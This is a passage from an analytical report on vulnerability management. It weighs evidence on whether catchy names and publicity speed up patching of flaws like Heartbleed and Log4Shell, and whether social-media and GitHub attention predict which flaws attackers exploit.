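The closest thing to a matched pair in this research is Heartbleed and a flaw from 2008, before logos for flaws became fashionable. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had shipped a faulty copy of OpenSSL that could produce only a few hundred thousand different keys, so an attacker could list them all. Another team had scanned for the weak keys at the time. Durumeric and colleagues compared how quickly owners dealt with each flaw, starting 8.7 days after each announcement and treating all servers with the same certificate as one owner. Owners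 repaired Heartbleed somewhat faster. The researchers thought the publicity "did indeed help", but added that the exact causes were hard to determine.

The comparison is less favourable to Heartbleed than it looks, because the standard for repair was lower in 2014. Owners then only had to update their software, whereas in 2008 they had to have a new certificate with a strong key. When Durumeric and colleagues compared certificate replacement in both cases, the owners affected by Heartbleed were slower. They reasonably suggest that this was because every weak Debian key was unsafe, while a Heartbleed key was unsafe only if somebody had stolen it. Whether Heartbleed was fixed sooner therefore depends on which part of the repair one counts. The comparison also starts more than a week in, so it leaves out the days when the headlines would have mattered most.

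Cobb, in an article on IBM's site Security Intelligence, argued that Heartbleed's name had made no difference. Three months after the disclosure of a flaw in Apache Cordova, a toolkit for building phone apps, 59% of banking apps still had it. Just over half of the servers affected by Heartbleed had the fix after two months, which Cobb considered only slightly different. If anything, Heartbleed was fixed faster, since only 41% of the apps were safe after three months. But rebuilding an app is a different job from updating a server, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the effect of names. The Heartbleed figure is also lower than the one from the scans, which found 73% of vulnerable sites repaired after one month. IBM must have counted different servers or used a different starting point.

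Red Hat, a company that sells Linux to businesses, has also published an argument against names. Christopher Robinson, who worked on its product security, wrote that "branding" a flaw does not get it fixed any faster. His main evidence is that Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still found more than 200,000 devices with Heartbleed in 2017. This is about a tenth of the two million servers that Durumeric and colleagues estimated were vulnerable two days after the announcement, although the two counts used different methods. Heartbleed's fame did not get every device fixed, but we can't tell from this whether fame speeds up fixes, because Robinson gives no such count for an unnamed flaw.

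Robinson's figures on Red Hat's work are more useful, because they suggest that a headline can do little to speed up fixes at a well-run vendor. Red Hat rates every flaw itself. In 2020, it had fixes ready for 31% of critical flaws within one business day, 89% within a week and all of them within a month. OpenSSL (2015) likewise reported that it fixed serious flaws faster than minor ones and released every high-severity fix in well under a month. Other people set the announcement dates for two named flaws, POODLE and Logjam, and OpenSSL had its response ready by those dates. A publicity launch can therefore work as a deadline, though a date agreed in private might work just as well.

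For most flaws, the first fix also comes too early for publicity to affect it. The Danish security company Secunia (2015) found that 83.1% of the flaws it recorded in 2014 had a fix on the day they became public. Thirty days later the figure was only 84.3%, so vendors that missed the first day mostly missed the first month too. Publicity can have more effect on vendors whose products contain someone else's code, as with the many copies of the Brotli decoder.

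Secunia found that more than 100 vendors fixed 600 products within 40 days of the Heartbleed news, according to CIO's *Catchy nicknames prompt more patching of vulnerabilities*. When OpenSSL released further fixes in August 2014, they got much less attention, and only 20 vendors followed, with fixes for 50 products. After 100 days, vendors had fixed 75 products, although Secunia's research director, Kasper Lindgaard, thought that about 200 were affected.

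A third case suggests that the name matters less than these two cases imply. The Register's *Start stockpiling tinned beans and ammo* (2015) reports that CCS Injection, an OpenSSL flaw from June 2014 that was far less famous than Heartbleed, led to fixes for 800 products. This is probably because more products contained it. According to Cox (2015), in *Don't judge the risk by the logo*, Heartbleed affected only version 6.5 of Red Hat's main product, because earlier versions contained an older OpenSSL, while CCS Injection affected most versions. Secunia also saw less danger in Heartbleed than the press did. Cyber Defense Magazine reports that Secunia rated it only "Moderately Critical", since an attacker could read data but not run code, and thought the June flaws had raised the stakes.

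A fair comparison of the three releases would require the share of affected products that got a fix. Only the August flaw has such a figure, about 38%, and it is based on Lindgaard's estimate.

Secunia's own annual review also fits poorly with the claim about catchy names. It shows how long six large software vendors took to tell customers that their products contained Heartbleed, Shellshock or the flaws in two of the later OpenSSL releases. Secunia had expected vendors to get faster with practice, but it called the response times "random" because a vendor could be quick with one flaw and slow with the next. In *Reviewing the Secunia 2015 Vulnerability Review (A Redux)*, jericho (2015) listed what he considered the review's errors. He had published competing figures the year before.

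### How quickly people fixed Log4Shell

Log4Shell was harder to fix than Heartbleed, because Log4j sits deep inside other programs and many firms did not know where they had it. The cloud security company Wiz and the consultancy EY followed more than 200 companies' cloud systems. Wiz's *Log4Shell 10 days later* (2021) reports that the average company had fixed 30% of its vulnerable machines and programs after six days and 45% after ten. Financial firms had fixed 50% and manufacturers 34%, although both had presumably seen the same news coverage.

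Qualys (2022), which scans customers' networks for flaws, found an average of 17 days between detecting Log4Shell and repairing it, and 12 days on systems that attackers could reach remotely. Such averages normally cover only completed repairs, so the typical wait was probably longer. After more than two months, 30% of the instances were still vulnerable, though this includes systems whose owners had blocked the attack in some other way. More than half of the affected installations were of products that their makers no longer supported, so their owners might have had no fix to install, however worried they were.

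Tenable (2022) reported that the share of machines and programs with Log4Shell fell from 10% in December 2021 to 2.5% by October 2022. Only 28% of organisations had removed the flaw completely. It also returned as firms added new systems with old copies of Log4j. Of the systems that were vulnerable, 29% had once been free of the flaw.

Software developers' responses can be measured in more detail because much of their work is public. *Drop it All or Pick it Up?* (Maeprasart, Ouni and Kula, 2024) studied 53 open-source Java projects. The median time from disclosure to a proposed Log4j fix was 4.88 days, and the median proposal was then open for only half a day. However, the study's data end on 27 December 2021, 17 days after disclosure. Projects that did nothing until January are therefore not counted as slow, which makes the 4.88-day median too low.

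The same study found that developers closed proposed changes of every kind faster after the disclosure than before. But they took longer to close the Log4Shell changes than the others, even though a typical Log4Shell change altered a single line. This result fits poorly with the idea that developers simply deal with famous flaws first. Perhaps they were being careful, or waiting for the next version of Log4j, since the first fix was followed by others. Half of the 208 comments that the researchers classified shared or requested information.

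Over a longer period, the Log4j repair looks slow. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) tracked every library in Maven, the main system for sharing and reusing Java code, that had depended on a vulnerable Log4j, either directly or through another library. Three months after disclosure, the newest versions of 65% of these libraries still depended on a vulnerable Log4j. That share took 308 days to fall to 50%.

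Log4Shell was still fixed more widely than most flaws. The same study covered 1,861 flaws in Java code, and 82% of them affected more than half of the libraries downstream when they became public. When the data end, on 1 April 2023, 59% of the 1,861 still did. Only about 29% of the flaws that started above half had therefore fallen below it, including Log4Shell. This is probably the best evidence that people repaired Log4Shell unusually thoroughly, although some of the other flaws were much newer and had had less time. We can't tell from it whether the name was the reason.

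*Tracing Vulnerabilities in Maven* (2025) gives another baseline, a median of 151 days for a package to adopt an available fix in code that it uses directly. This is about thirty times the 4.88 days for Log4Shell, but the difference does not show how much fame speeds up repair, because the 4.88 days measure only the time to a proposed fix and the 17-day window had already excluded the slow projects. In *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025), Java projects that released new versions often tended to deal with severe flaws faster, including Log4Shell, so such projects would probably have fixed it promptly whatever it was called.

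### Why raw comparisons mislead

Only one of these studies looks at attention across many flaws at once. Al Rashid's *A Mere Five Percent of Vulnerable Enterprises Fix Their Issues Every Month* follows 140 flaws at 101,201 organisations, using scans by Bitsight, a company that rates firms' security. Typically, about 5% of the organisations that still had a flaw got rid of it each month. At that pace, the number of affected organisations halves in about 14 months. Some flaws disappeared much faster. Al Rashid classed a flaw as "rapid" if the share of organisations still affected was clearly below the trend line for medium-severity flaws.

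The rapid group included 21 of the 55 flaws mentioned on Twitter (38.2%) and 12 of the 85 not mentioned there (14.1%). The gap was larger for CISA briefings. The rapid group included 55.3% of the flaws that CISA had covered in a briefing and 11.8% of those it had not. With 140 flaws, differences this large would rarely occur by chance.

There are other explanations besides attention, though. Al Rashid looked for rapid repair only among high and critical flaws, but the two Twitter groups add up to all 140 flaws, so they seem to include the medium ones. If people tweet less about medium flaws, as one would expect, including them would lower the figure for unmentioned flaws and exaggerate Twitter's effect. It is also unclear whether the discussion came before the fixes. People discussed the typical critical flaw in the rapid group for 125 days, against 10 days for other critical flaws, and Al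 Rashid accepts that the discussion may have continued after most organisations had installed the fix. The study also measured attention, not names, so it treats a widely tweeted flaw that has only a number the same as one with a name and logo.

The effect of a name is hard to isolate because finders, journalists and administrators all react to the same facts. A flaw that is easy to exploit and present in millions of machines is more likely to get a name, press coverage, an official warning and a fast repair, and the repair would probably be fast without the name. Log4Shell had the maximum severity score of 10. In its first week, attackers made around two million attempts an hour to exploit it, according to a figure from the internet company Akamai cited in *Unraveling Log4Shell* (Doll, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025). CISA ordered federal agencies to update or remove the affected software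 by 24 December. All of this happened within about two weeks, so a graph of Log4Shell repairs cannot show how much of their speed came from the name.

It is unclear how much attacks speed up fixes. Cyentia's *The Fast and the Frivolous*, an analysis of external scans, found little evidence that organisations fix exploited flaws faster. If that is right, attacks explain less of why famous flaws are fixed quickly than one might think. But Bitsight's *A Global View of CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) found that organisations took 175 days to resolve half of the cases involving flaws on CISA's list of exploited flaws, and 621 days for other flaws. Until somebody reconciles these findings, any comparison of named and unnamed flaws has to account for attacks.

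Press coverage can also come too late to be the cause of faster fixes. In Tenable's example, the Confluence flaw CVE-2019-3396, coverage followed the attacks. A plot of fixes for that flaw against news stories would probably show a rise around the time of the coverage, and readers might credit journalists for it even though many administrators were reacting to the attacks.

The choice of examples also biases the evidence. Heartbleed and Log4Shell are the most famous named flaws. Of the dozens of other flaws with "bleed" or "shell" in their names, most got far less coverage, and hardly anyone has measured how fast people fixed them. The available figures describe names that drew wide attention, and the effect may be close to zero for a flaw that people forgot within a week.

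### The old Windows flaws

Cris Thomas said his team at IBM kept finding old Windows flaws but rarely Heartbleed. This comparison seems at first to avoid some of these problems, because it is between flaws that remain years later. He gave Axios two examples by their Microsoft security bulletin numbers, "boring old MS08-067 and MS17-010".

The flaws fixed by MS17-010 were widely publicized, however. EternalBlue, an attack tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, exploited them, and the WannaCry ransomware used EternalBlue to spread around the world in May 2017. WannaCry was at least as prominent in the news as Heartbleed. The flaw fixed by MS08-067 was also linked to a famous name, because the Conficker worm spread through it. If publicity were enough to get rid of a flaw, these should have been among the first to disappear.

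Heartbleed mostly affected web servers, which anyone on the internet can test and which their owners replace fairly often. It existed in OpenSSL releases from only two years. The Windows flaws affected many versions of the system, including old ones that run factory machines or hospital equipment inside company networks, where an update may break something. Thomas's team is paid to break into such networks, so it looks where old Windows machines survive. These explanations are simpler than another possible one, which is that the Windows names belonged to the attacks and not to the flaws. Someone who has heard of WannaCry knows to fear ransomware but may not know which update to install, whereas heartbleed.com told readers which one they needed. Thomas's observation is interesting as a record of which flaws last, but the contrast between named and unnamed flaws does not hold.

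### A fairer test

A better study would compare pairs of flaws in the same product, one named and one unnamed, with similar severity scores and similar numbers of affected machines. Attackers would have to be using both or neither. Such pairs should exist, because how dangerous a flaw is only loosely predicts whether it gets a name. Cox reviewed a year of flaws in Red Hat's products and found that the branded flaws only partly overlapped with the ones that mattered. "Grinch" got a name and press coverage without being a security flaw. An unnamed flaw in JBoss, Red Hat's software for running business applications, let attackers run code remotely and had a public exploit.

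Freak, a named OpenSSL flaw from March 2015, and CCS Injection, a less famous one from June 2014, look like a promising pair to compare. Both required an attacker to intercept traffic, and Cox knew of no attacks that used either. Freak affected programs that connect to a server, so a study would have to track machines that run such programs for both flaws.

For each flaw, the researchers would then plot the share of machines still vulnerable on each day after the fix came out. Nappa, Johnson and colleagues did this in *The Attack of the Clones* for 1,593 flaws on 8.4 million Windows computers, using survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that doctors use to compare how long patients live. Repairing half of the vulnerable computers typically took 45 days, but only 24 for software developers' computers and 18 for security analysts'. Programs that updated themselves were also repaired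 faster. The named and unnamed flaws in each pair would therefore have to match on the type of user and the way updates arrive, or the study might measure the effects of those differences instead of the effect of the name. Nappa and colleagues also grouped flaws that the same new version repaired. A named and an unnamed flaw that share an update cannot form a useful pair, since anyone who installs it fixes both at once.

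Matching alone would not be enough, because the people who choose names may know things about a flaw that its score doesn't reflect. Researchers can also compare how the repair rates of the two flaws in a pair change after one is named. Suppose, with invented numbers, that administrators repair 2% of the remaining machines per day for both flaws. After one is named, its rate rises to 5%, while the other's rises to 3% because of general alarm that week. The name and its publicity would account for the extra two-point rise. This assumes that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the name, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether they rose and fell by similar amounts before it.

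Heartbleed cannot be used to test whether a name speeds up fixing, because its name and its fix became public on the same day. Flaws that outsiders named later are better candidates, such as Text4Shell, whose finder had reported it quietly, or the Brotli flaw, which was given several names after the first announcement. Researchers would also have to record when attacks began and analyse the days after that separately. For Brotli, this would leave very little time to study before the attacks, because the first known attempts came six days after the fix.

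A famous flaw may also change how quickly people fix the unnamed flaw it is compared with. If administrators install every pending update at the same time, they fix the unnamed flaw sooner, and the name's effect looks too small. If they postpone other updates to deal with the famous flaw, they fix the unnamed one later, and the effect looks too big. Maeprasart and colleagues saw developers speed up on all their pending changes after Log4Shell, so it would be safer to pick some of the comparison flaws from quieter months.

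Researchers could test the effect of a name separately from press coverage by adapting the Heartbleed notification experiment. They would email the operators of vulnerable machines about the same little-known flaw, randomly including either a catchy name or only the CVE number in each message. CERT/CC's Vulnonym, which assigned random names, almost allowed a similar experiment, but it named every new flaw, so there was no unnamed group for comparison.

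## Do trending lists and online attention point to the flaws attackers use?

Fixing famous flaws first would do little harm if attackers also preferred them. Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly than the effect of names on repair. They have mostly counted mentions on Twitter (now X) or, more recently, people who show interest in exploit code on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. A flaw with a high count on either site is far more likely than an average one to be used by attackers. But most of the flaws that attackers use never attract that much attention.

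### How a trending list works

The best-known trending list was CVE Trends, a free website by the security researcher Simon Bell. Bell's program received tweets through Twitter's API (application programming interface, a service that lets other programs fetch data) and picked out the CVE numbers people were discussing. It then added details from the National Vulnerability Database and GitHub, according to Bell's announcement, *CVE trends*. It later included Reddit posts. Visitors could see which flaws were discussed most over the past day or week.

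Sprocket Security, a company that tests its clients' defences by breaking into their systems, used the site to find flaws it could exploit before clients installed a fix. The company complained that people "spammed" Twitter with flaws that nobody could realistically exploit. It found that the number of GitHub repositories (project folders) for a flaw was the best sign on the site that usable exploit code existed. It wrote a small program that read the list every morning and ignored any flaw with no repositories.

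### After Twitter closed its data

In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API within days (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9*, 2023). It did so later than planned, after publishing new prices (Engadget, *Twitter shut off its free API*). A $100-a-month plan covered 10,000 tweets, and plans for heavy users started at $42,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab. Carvalho (2023), who had used CVE Trends every day, learned from Bell's Twitter account on 12 June that the new restrictions had taken the site down. Carvalho looked for an alternative and found that "nothing really compares".

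The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, began collecting tweets with CVE numbers in July 2021. It counted about 1,270 original tweets on a normal weekday and 460 on a weekend day, enough to use up Twitter's $100 data plan in about ten days. The institute's *The Death of Infosec Twitter* (2023) describes a sharp fall in these tweets around the end of April 2023. By July the weekday average was down 74%, to 333. When the institute tried to remove automated announcements, the fall was even steeper, from over 500 tweets a day to 66. These figures suggest that bots had posted about half of the tweets about flaws even before the fall. The institute lost its free access on 12 July 2023 and decided that the data was no longer worth paying for.

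Several lists have since replaced CVE Trends. Intruder, a company that scans customers' systems for flaws, built one called cvemon. Wallis explains in *Introducing Your New Favorite Resource For Staying Ahead Of Threats* that cvemon shows the ten flaws people discussed most on social media in the past 24 hours. Each gets a "hype score" out of 100, measured against the year's highest levels.

An Outlook flaw topped Intruder's *Trending now* list one day in November 2026, with a trending score of 40. Its severity score was a medium 6.5, but attackers had used it before Microsoft released a fix and it was already on the KEV list, so in this case attention was a better guide than severity. A flaw in Bitcoin Core, the software that runs much of the Bitcoin network, came second, although few companies run the program, a fix had been available for a year, and the flaw could not be used to steal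 money. The PHP flaws known as PHP2Shell took the next two places. The last four flaws had trending scores of 4, 1, 1 and 1, so on a quiet day a flaw can reach the top ten with hardly anyone talking about it.

Attackers had already used at least six of those ten flaws, compared with somewhere between 0.5% and 5% of all published flaws. But this is one day's list, and some of the flaws were on it because of the attacks. A team that learned of the Outlook flaw from the list got a useful reminder, but not much of an early warning. Intruder's "Exploit known" label would not have helped much in sorting the list. It was missing from both PHP flaws, which attackers were using on a large scale, but present on a GitLab flaw that, according to its own description, had no confirmed attacks.

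A broader list, the security company Mondoo's *Real-time vulnerability trends from news, Mastodon, and Bluesky*, covered 6,423 flaws in November 2026 but only 9,317 articles and posts, about one and a half per flaw. With so few mentions, a handful of automated accounts can make a flaw trend. At least seven flaws were listed because accounts had reported them in the standard software packages for AWS Lambda, an Amazon cloud service. Some of those flaws could only slow down or crash a program.

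Contributors to a list on GCVE's *Look up vulnerabilities across multiple sources* mark whether they have only seen a flaw discussed, confirmed that it is real, found a published proof of concept or observed an attack. A security team can therefore look only at the attacks, provided that the contributors label them correctly.

### Predicting attacks from tweets

Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015) made the first serious attempt to predict attacks from social media in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*. They collected 287,717 tweets posted between February 2014 and January 2015 that mentioned CVE numbers. After they excluded older flaws, 5,865 flaws were left. They counted a flaw as used by attackers if its CVE number appeared in the descriptions of attacks that Symantec's security products could recognise. Only 77 of the flaws, or 1.3%, met this test.

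Heartbleed got more than 25,000 tweets, while the typical flaw got 14. Attackers had used 11 of the 24 flaws with more than 1,000 tweets. This 46% rate was about 35 times the average. But those 11 were only 14% of the exploited flaws, so a team that fixed only the most-tweeted flaws would have missed most of the ones attackers used. Close to half of the exploited flaws had fewer than 50 tweets each.

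Sabottke and colleagues then trained a program to tell exploited flaws from the rest. It used the words in the tweets, facts about the people who posted them, severity scores and details from public databases. The researchers removed words tied to the year's famous flaws, such as Heartbleed and Shellshock, because those words were good predictors in 2014 but would not have helped recognise the next dangerous flaw. The famous flaws also made the data noisier, because thousands of people tweeted about them without adding any information about attacks.

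At the setting the researchers chose, 45% of the flaws that the program flagged had been exploited in real attacks. Selecting flaws by CVSS severity score alone kept that share below 9%, whatever the cut-off. The program typically flagged a flaw two days before Symantec recorded the attack. It flagged Heartbleed three hours after the first tweet about it, and other researchers detected the first attacks 21 hours after the announcement. Heartbleed was an easy case, however, because people in the field already knew by then that it was serious.

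The 45% figure may be too low, because Symantec sold no security product for Linux and so rarely recorded attacks on it. The researchers knew of one exploited Linux flaw that their data counted as safe. But they mostly trained the program on a random half of the year's flaws, so it could learn from December's attacks before classifying a flaw from March, an advantage that a real security team would not have.

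De Sousa, de Faria and Miani (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Twitter-based Exploit Detectors*, tested how much this mattered. When they trained and tested a newer program on shuffled flaws from 2018, it had a precision of 70% and found 55% of the exploited flaws. When they trained it on 2017 data and tested it on 2018 data, precision fell to 33%, and it found only 17%. Adding data from 2015 and 2016 did not help. They suspect that groups of related flaws explain the difference, such as the six connected with the WannaCry ransomware. If shuffling puts three of the six in the training data and three in the test, the program is tested on flaws very similar to those it was trained on. A team trying to predict next month's attacks has only earlier data to train on, as in the second test.

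De Sousa and colleagues also found that, in most of their tests, facts about the tweets and their authors were more useful than the tweets' wording. They suggest that "who said it" may matter more than "what was said". This is a problem for a trending list that only counts mentions, because it gives a researcher who has seen an attack the same weight as someone repeating a headline.

### Tweets, headlines and exploit code

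In early 2022, Kenna Security, which sold software for ranking flaws, and the Cyentia Institute used repair data from 500 firms to simulate several ways of choosing what to fix. Kenna's co-founder Ed Bellis told Infosecurity Magazine that fixing the flaws with the most Twitter mentions reduced a firm's "exploitability" about twice as well as following CVSS. Fixing flaws with public exploit code worked 11 times as well as following CVSS, he said.

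These multiples come from a simulation that measured exploitability with EPSS, the daily forecast of exploitation, and did not count prevented attacks, according to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 8*. Published exploit code can raise a flaw's EPSS estimate, so this measure favored the strategy of fixing flaws with exploit code. It may also have favored the strategy based on tweets, since Cyentia began collecting them in 2021 to see whether they would improve EPSS. The ranking of the three strategies is believable because the studies of real attacks also found that CVSS was a poor guide, but the exact multiples are less trustworthy.

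The third version of EPSS used tweets. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) counted original tweets about each flaw over the past 7, 30 and 90 days and did not try to filter out bots. These counts were only three of the model's many variables. Akhoundali and colleagues think that EPSS stopped using them after free access to tweets ended.

In the mid-2010s, tweets about security flaws often linked to working exploit code, though others might joke about a flaw's name or link to a news story. The security company Recorded Future found about 12,000 references to proof-of-concept exploits in roughly a year, most of them spread through social media, mainly Twitter, according to SecurityWeek. Twitter may therefore have been useful as a warning partly because people shared links to exploit code there.

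Researchers have tested news coverage much less. The National Vulnerability Database labels links to press stories, but when Jacobs and colleagues collected their data, only 124 flaws had a link with that label, while 54,633 had one labelled as an exploit. Journalists had clearly written about more than 124 flaws in two decades, so the label can't be used to measure coverage. The studies of tweets and exploit code cannot show that headlines point to the flaws attackers use. Meltdown and Spectre are a reason to doubt it, since they got enormous coverage but had no known attacks in their first year.

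### The GitHub Popularity Metric

With Twitter's data gone, Akhoundali and colleagues turned to GitHub, which had by then replaced older archives as the main place to share exploit code. Their GitHub Popularity Metric (GPM) counts the people who take an interest in a flaw's exploit repositories. On GitHub, a user can "star" a repository, which works like a bookmark or a "like", or "fork" it, which makes a personal copy. For a flaw *c*, the score is

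GPM(*c*) = |{*u* : user *u* created, starred or forked at least one repository linked to *c*}|

The vertical bars give the number of members of the set, so each person counts once, however active they are. If one person uploads exploit code and another stars it, copies it and stars a rival version, the score is 2.

The researchers searched GitHub for repositories that mentioned a CVE number, using data up to 11 February 2026. They kept only repositories that mentioned a single flaw and were created after its CVE number was reserved. This left 19,024 repositories covering 7,978 flaws. The whole collection took a day and a half on one laptop, so others could repeat the work.

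One of the researchers checked 200 of the repositories by hand and judged only 1% to be irrelevant. But a repository counted as relevant even if it held a scanner, a patch or no working code, because the aim was to measure interest. The score also does not distinguish between attackers collecting tools, students, and administrators who want to test a server.

To turn the score into a yes-or-no test, the researchers looked for the cut-off with the best F-score, a single number that combines precision and recall and would be 1 for a perfect test. The best cut-off was 12 people. They compared the flagged flaws with 4,610 that attackers are known to have used, nearly all of them from VulnCheck's list. Their counts can be arranged by how much interest each flaw drew:

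| People interested on GitHub | Flaws | Known exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 2,012 | 873 | 43% |
| 1 to 11 | 5,966 | 525 | 9% |
| No repository for that flaw alone | about 324,600 | 3,212 | 1% |

Flaws that draw more interest on GitHub are more likely to be attacked. A flaw that has interested 12 or more people there is about thirty times as likely as the average flaw to be on the exploited list. Even a repository that almost nobody has noticed is a sign that a flaw is more likely to be exploited.

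The share of exploited flaws that the test misses depends on which ones are counted. It caught 873, which is 62% of the exploited flaws that have a repository but only 19% of all 4,610. The researchers report an F-score of 0.512 for the latest data, which matches the 62% figure. If the other exploited flaws are included, the F-score falls to 0.26. Changing the cut-off would not help much, because 70% of the exploited flaws have no repository of their own and therefore no score. The researchers acknowledge that this low coverage is the metric's main weakness.

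The share of exploited flaws that were popular may be lower than 19%. The makers of EPSS, who count more kinds of evidence, had seen attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws by the end of 2022. Even if attackers had used all 2,012 popular flaws, these would make up at most 16% of that total. The share of popular flaws that were exploited, by contrast, may be higher than 43%, because some of the 1,139 with no known attacks have probably been used without appearing on a public list. The researchers highlight 658 popular flaws that did not appear in the exploited lists, in two well-known collections of attack and scanning tools, or among the flaws that EPSS rated at 40% or higher. These could be overlooked dangers or false alarms, and someone would have to check whether attackers had used them.

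The cut-off may also be less stable than it looks. The best value for each year ranged from 11 to 27, yet using the previous year's value never lowered the F-score by more than 3%. But the result for 2026 is identical to the result for all the flaws together, so each year's test seems to have included the flaws from earlier years. If so, consecutive tests shared most of their flaws, which would make their results similar.

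### Whether interest comes before attacks

Akhoundali and colleagues call their metric "predictive rather than reactive". If people starred exploit code because CISA had just added the flaw to its KEV list, the score would only repeat information already in the list, so the researchers compared interest before and after each listing. For 412 flaws, interactions averaged 176 in the busiest 30 days before the listing and 14 in the busiest 30 days after it. Daily interest did not start to climb after a listing either.

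This is good evidence that the KEV list does not create the popularity of these flaws. It does not show that the popularity came before the attacks, because CISA lists a flaw only after an attack, sometimes very long after. For example, flaws that attackers used before the list began in November 2021 could only be added later. Interest in such a flaw could rise in response to the attacks, fade, and still seem to have predicted the listing.

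The choice of flaws also favours the claim. The researchers included a flaw only if it had some recorded interest on GitHub shortly before CISA listed it. This excludes flaws that GitHub users noticed only after CISA listed them, which would count against the claim. The 412 flaws included are about a quarter of CISA's list. The paper also seems to apply another condition that it does not explain. The sample shrinks from 493 flaws for a two-day window to 259 for a one-year window, although a longer window should include more flaws.

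Online attention can come before or after a flaw is listed as exploited. In January 2022, Red Hat disclosed a flaw in a standard Linux component, and within three days 68 repositories had drawn 2,074 people. The flaw joined the KEV list that June, after attacks were detected, so anyone who acted on the score in January would have been months ahead of the listing. For a WordPress theme flaw in February 2024, VulnCheck had already listed the flaw as exploited when the exploit code appeared on GitHub.

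The metric has an advantage for flaws that official sources have overlooked. Early in their study, the researchers noticed a high score, 166, for a flaw whose CVE record had the status "rejected". A few days later, somebody leaked the internal chats of the ransomware group Black Basta, which mentioned the flaw. The record's status changed to "published" in March 2025. EPSS scores only published records, so it could not have scored the flaw while its record was rejected. The researchers later reported other popular but unpublished flaws to MITRE, which then published several of them.

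The 43% comes from comparing scores and attack lists in February 2026. The scores reflected all the interest that had built up by then, some of which may well have resulted from the attacks. A proper test of prediction would record each flaw's score on a given day, exclude flaws attackers had already used, and check which of the others they used in the following month.

### What EPSS took from it

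The researchers gave their data to the EPSS team, and the fifth version of EPSS includes a modified form of the metric. The modified metric adds up all stars, forks and "watches" (requests to be notified of changes) without checking whether they come from different people.

The new version came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model would score 1. The announcement attributes the gain to better modelling, more accurate probabilities and a better program for recognising exploit code, along with smaller improvements to the data. It does not report how much of the gain, if any, came from the GitHub counts, so the improvement is little help in judging how useful popularity is by itself.

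Akhoundali and colleagues also argue that their metric "strongly aligns" with EPSS, but the evidence is weaker than that phrase suggests. For each flaw, they compared the daily EPSS estimate with the running total of interest on GitHub, and found a statistically significant correlation in 95% of cases for the third version of EPSS. The median correlation was a moderate 0.41. They left out about 60% of the flaws because there was too little data or one of the two numbers never changed. A running total can only go up, so it will correlate with anything else that moves steadily in one direction.

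Combining sources is still sensible because interest on GitHub gives no information about most flaws, and EPSS can use other data for those. Unlike a fixed cut-off of 12 people, a model can also learn to give less weight to stars if they stop being informative.

### Bots, fake accounts and bought stars

Anyone who can open an account can inflate a measure of attention. In February 2015, Sabottke and colleagues found a website that sold Twitter accounts at $17 per thousand, so all 15,000 in stock would have cost less than $300. In their simulations of attacks on their program using such accounts, a million tweets with random CVE numbers and security words did not push its precision below 50%. An attacker who copied the wording of tweets about exploited flaws could reduce it to about 30%, and one who also gave the fake accounts realistic numbers of friends and followers could reduce it to about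 20%.

That was still better than CVSS alone, partly because the program also used information that Twitter users could not change. Using only tweets from the fifth of users with the best record of tweeting about real exploits gave similar precision and made cheap attacks harder. A list that ranks flaws by the number of mentions has neither protection unless its operator adds one.

Fake stars are already common on GitHub. Akhoundali and colleagues cite research that found 4.5 million suspected ones across the site. Some people use them to make malware look trustworthy, including fake exploits that infect whoever runs them. GitHub removes many of these repositories and accounts, which limits the long-term effect. The researchers worry most that somebody could buy stars for many unimportant flaws to waste defenders' time.

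Because the GPM counts each person once, pushing an unknown flaw over the cut-off takes 12 accounts. That is not many, but one account cannot do it alone. The version in EPSS lacks this protection, since a single account that stars 12 repositories for the same flaw adds 12 to the total. The effect on EPSS's final estimate may be small, because the estimate also depends on much other evidence. As the researchers were finishing their paper, GitHub stopped showing which users had starred a repository. Unless GitHub reverses the decision, nobody outside the company can count distinct people in new data, and the original GPM will have to switch to simple totals too.

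Sabottke and colleagues point out that an attacker can add messages to Twitter but cannot remove genuine ones. Faked interest therefore mostly causes false alarms in a program that scores each flaw separately. A top-ten list is easier to distort, because each faked entry pushes a real one off it. On the day in November when three of Intruder's ten places went to flaws with a hype score of 1, very few fake posts would probably have been enough to displace a real entry.

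## Does publicity help attackers as well as defenders?

Attackers can read the same headlines, trending lists and GitHub pages as security teams, so when a flaw becomes public, they learn what to look for as defenders learn what to repair. Even the fix helps attackers, because it shows which part of the code was faulty. Whether publicity makes people safer depends largely on whether they install the fix before attackers start using the flaw.

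Publicity can bring attacks forward enough to cancel almost all the early benefit of faster repairs, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose administrators repair 2% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day, and attacks begin on day 20. About 67% of the machines are still vulnerable at that point. Now suppose that headlines raise the daily rate to 5% but also bring the first attacks forward to day 8. About 66% are still vulnerable when the attacks begin. The headlines help defenders after that, as long as the higher repair rate lasts, because the number of vulnerable machines falls faster.

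### Attacks before and after disclosure

Bilge and Dumitras searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone announced them. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises the results. The secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, and after disclosure the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. That is the largest rise, and it probably started from a very low base, since people who know a secret flaw have good reason to use it sparingly. The figure also counts attacks rather than break-ins, and some of the later attacks must have hit machines that already had the fix.

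*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites a 2006 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that disclosing a flaw and releasing a fix both make attacks more frequent in the short run. Mitra and Ransbotham found in 2015 that both also make attacks come earlier.

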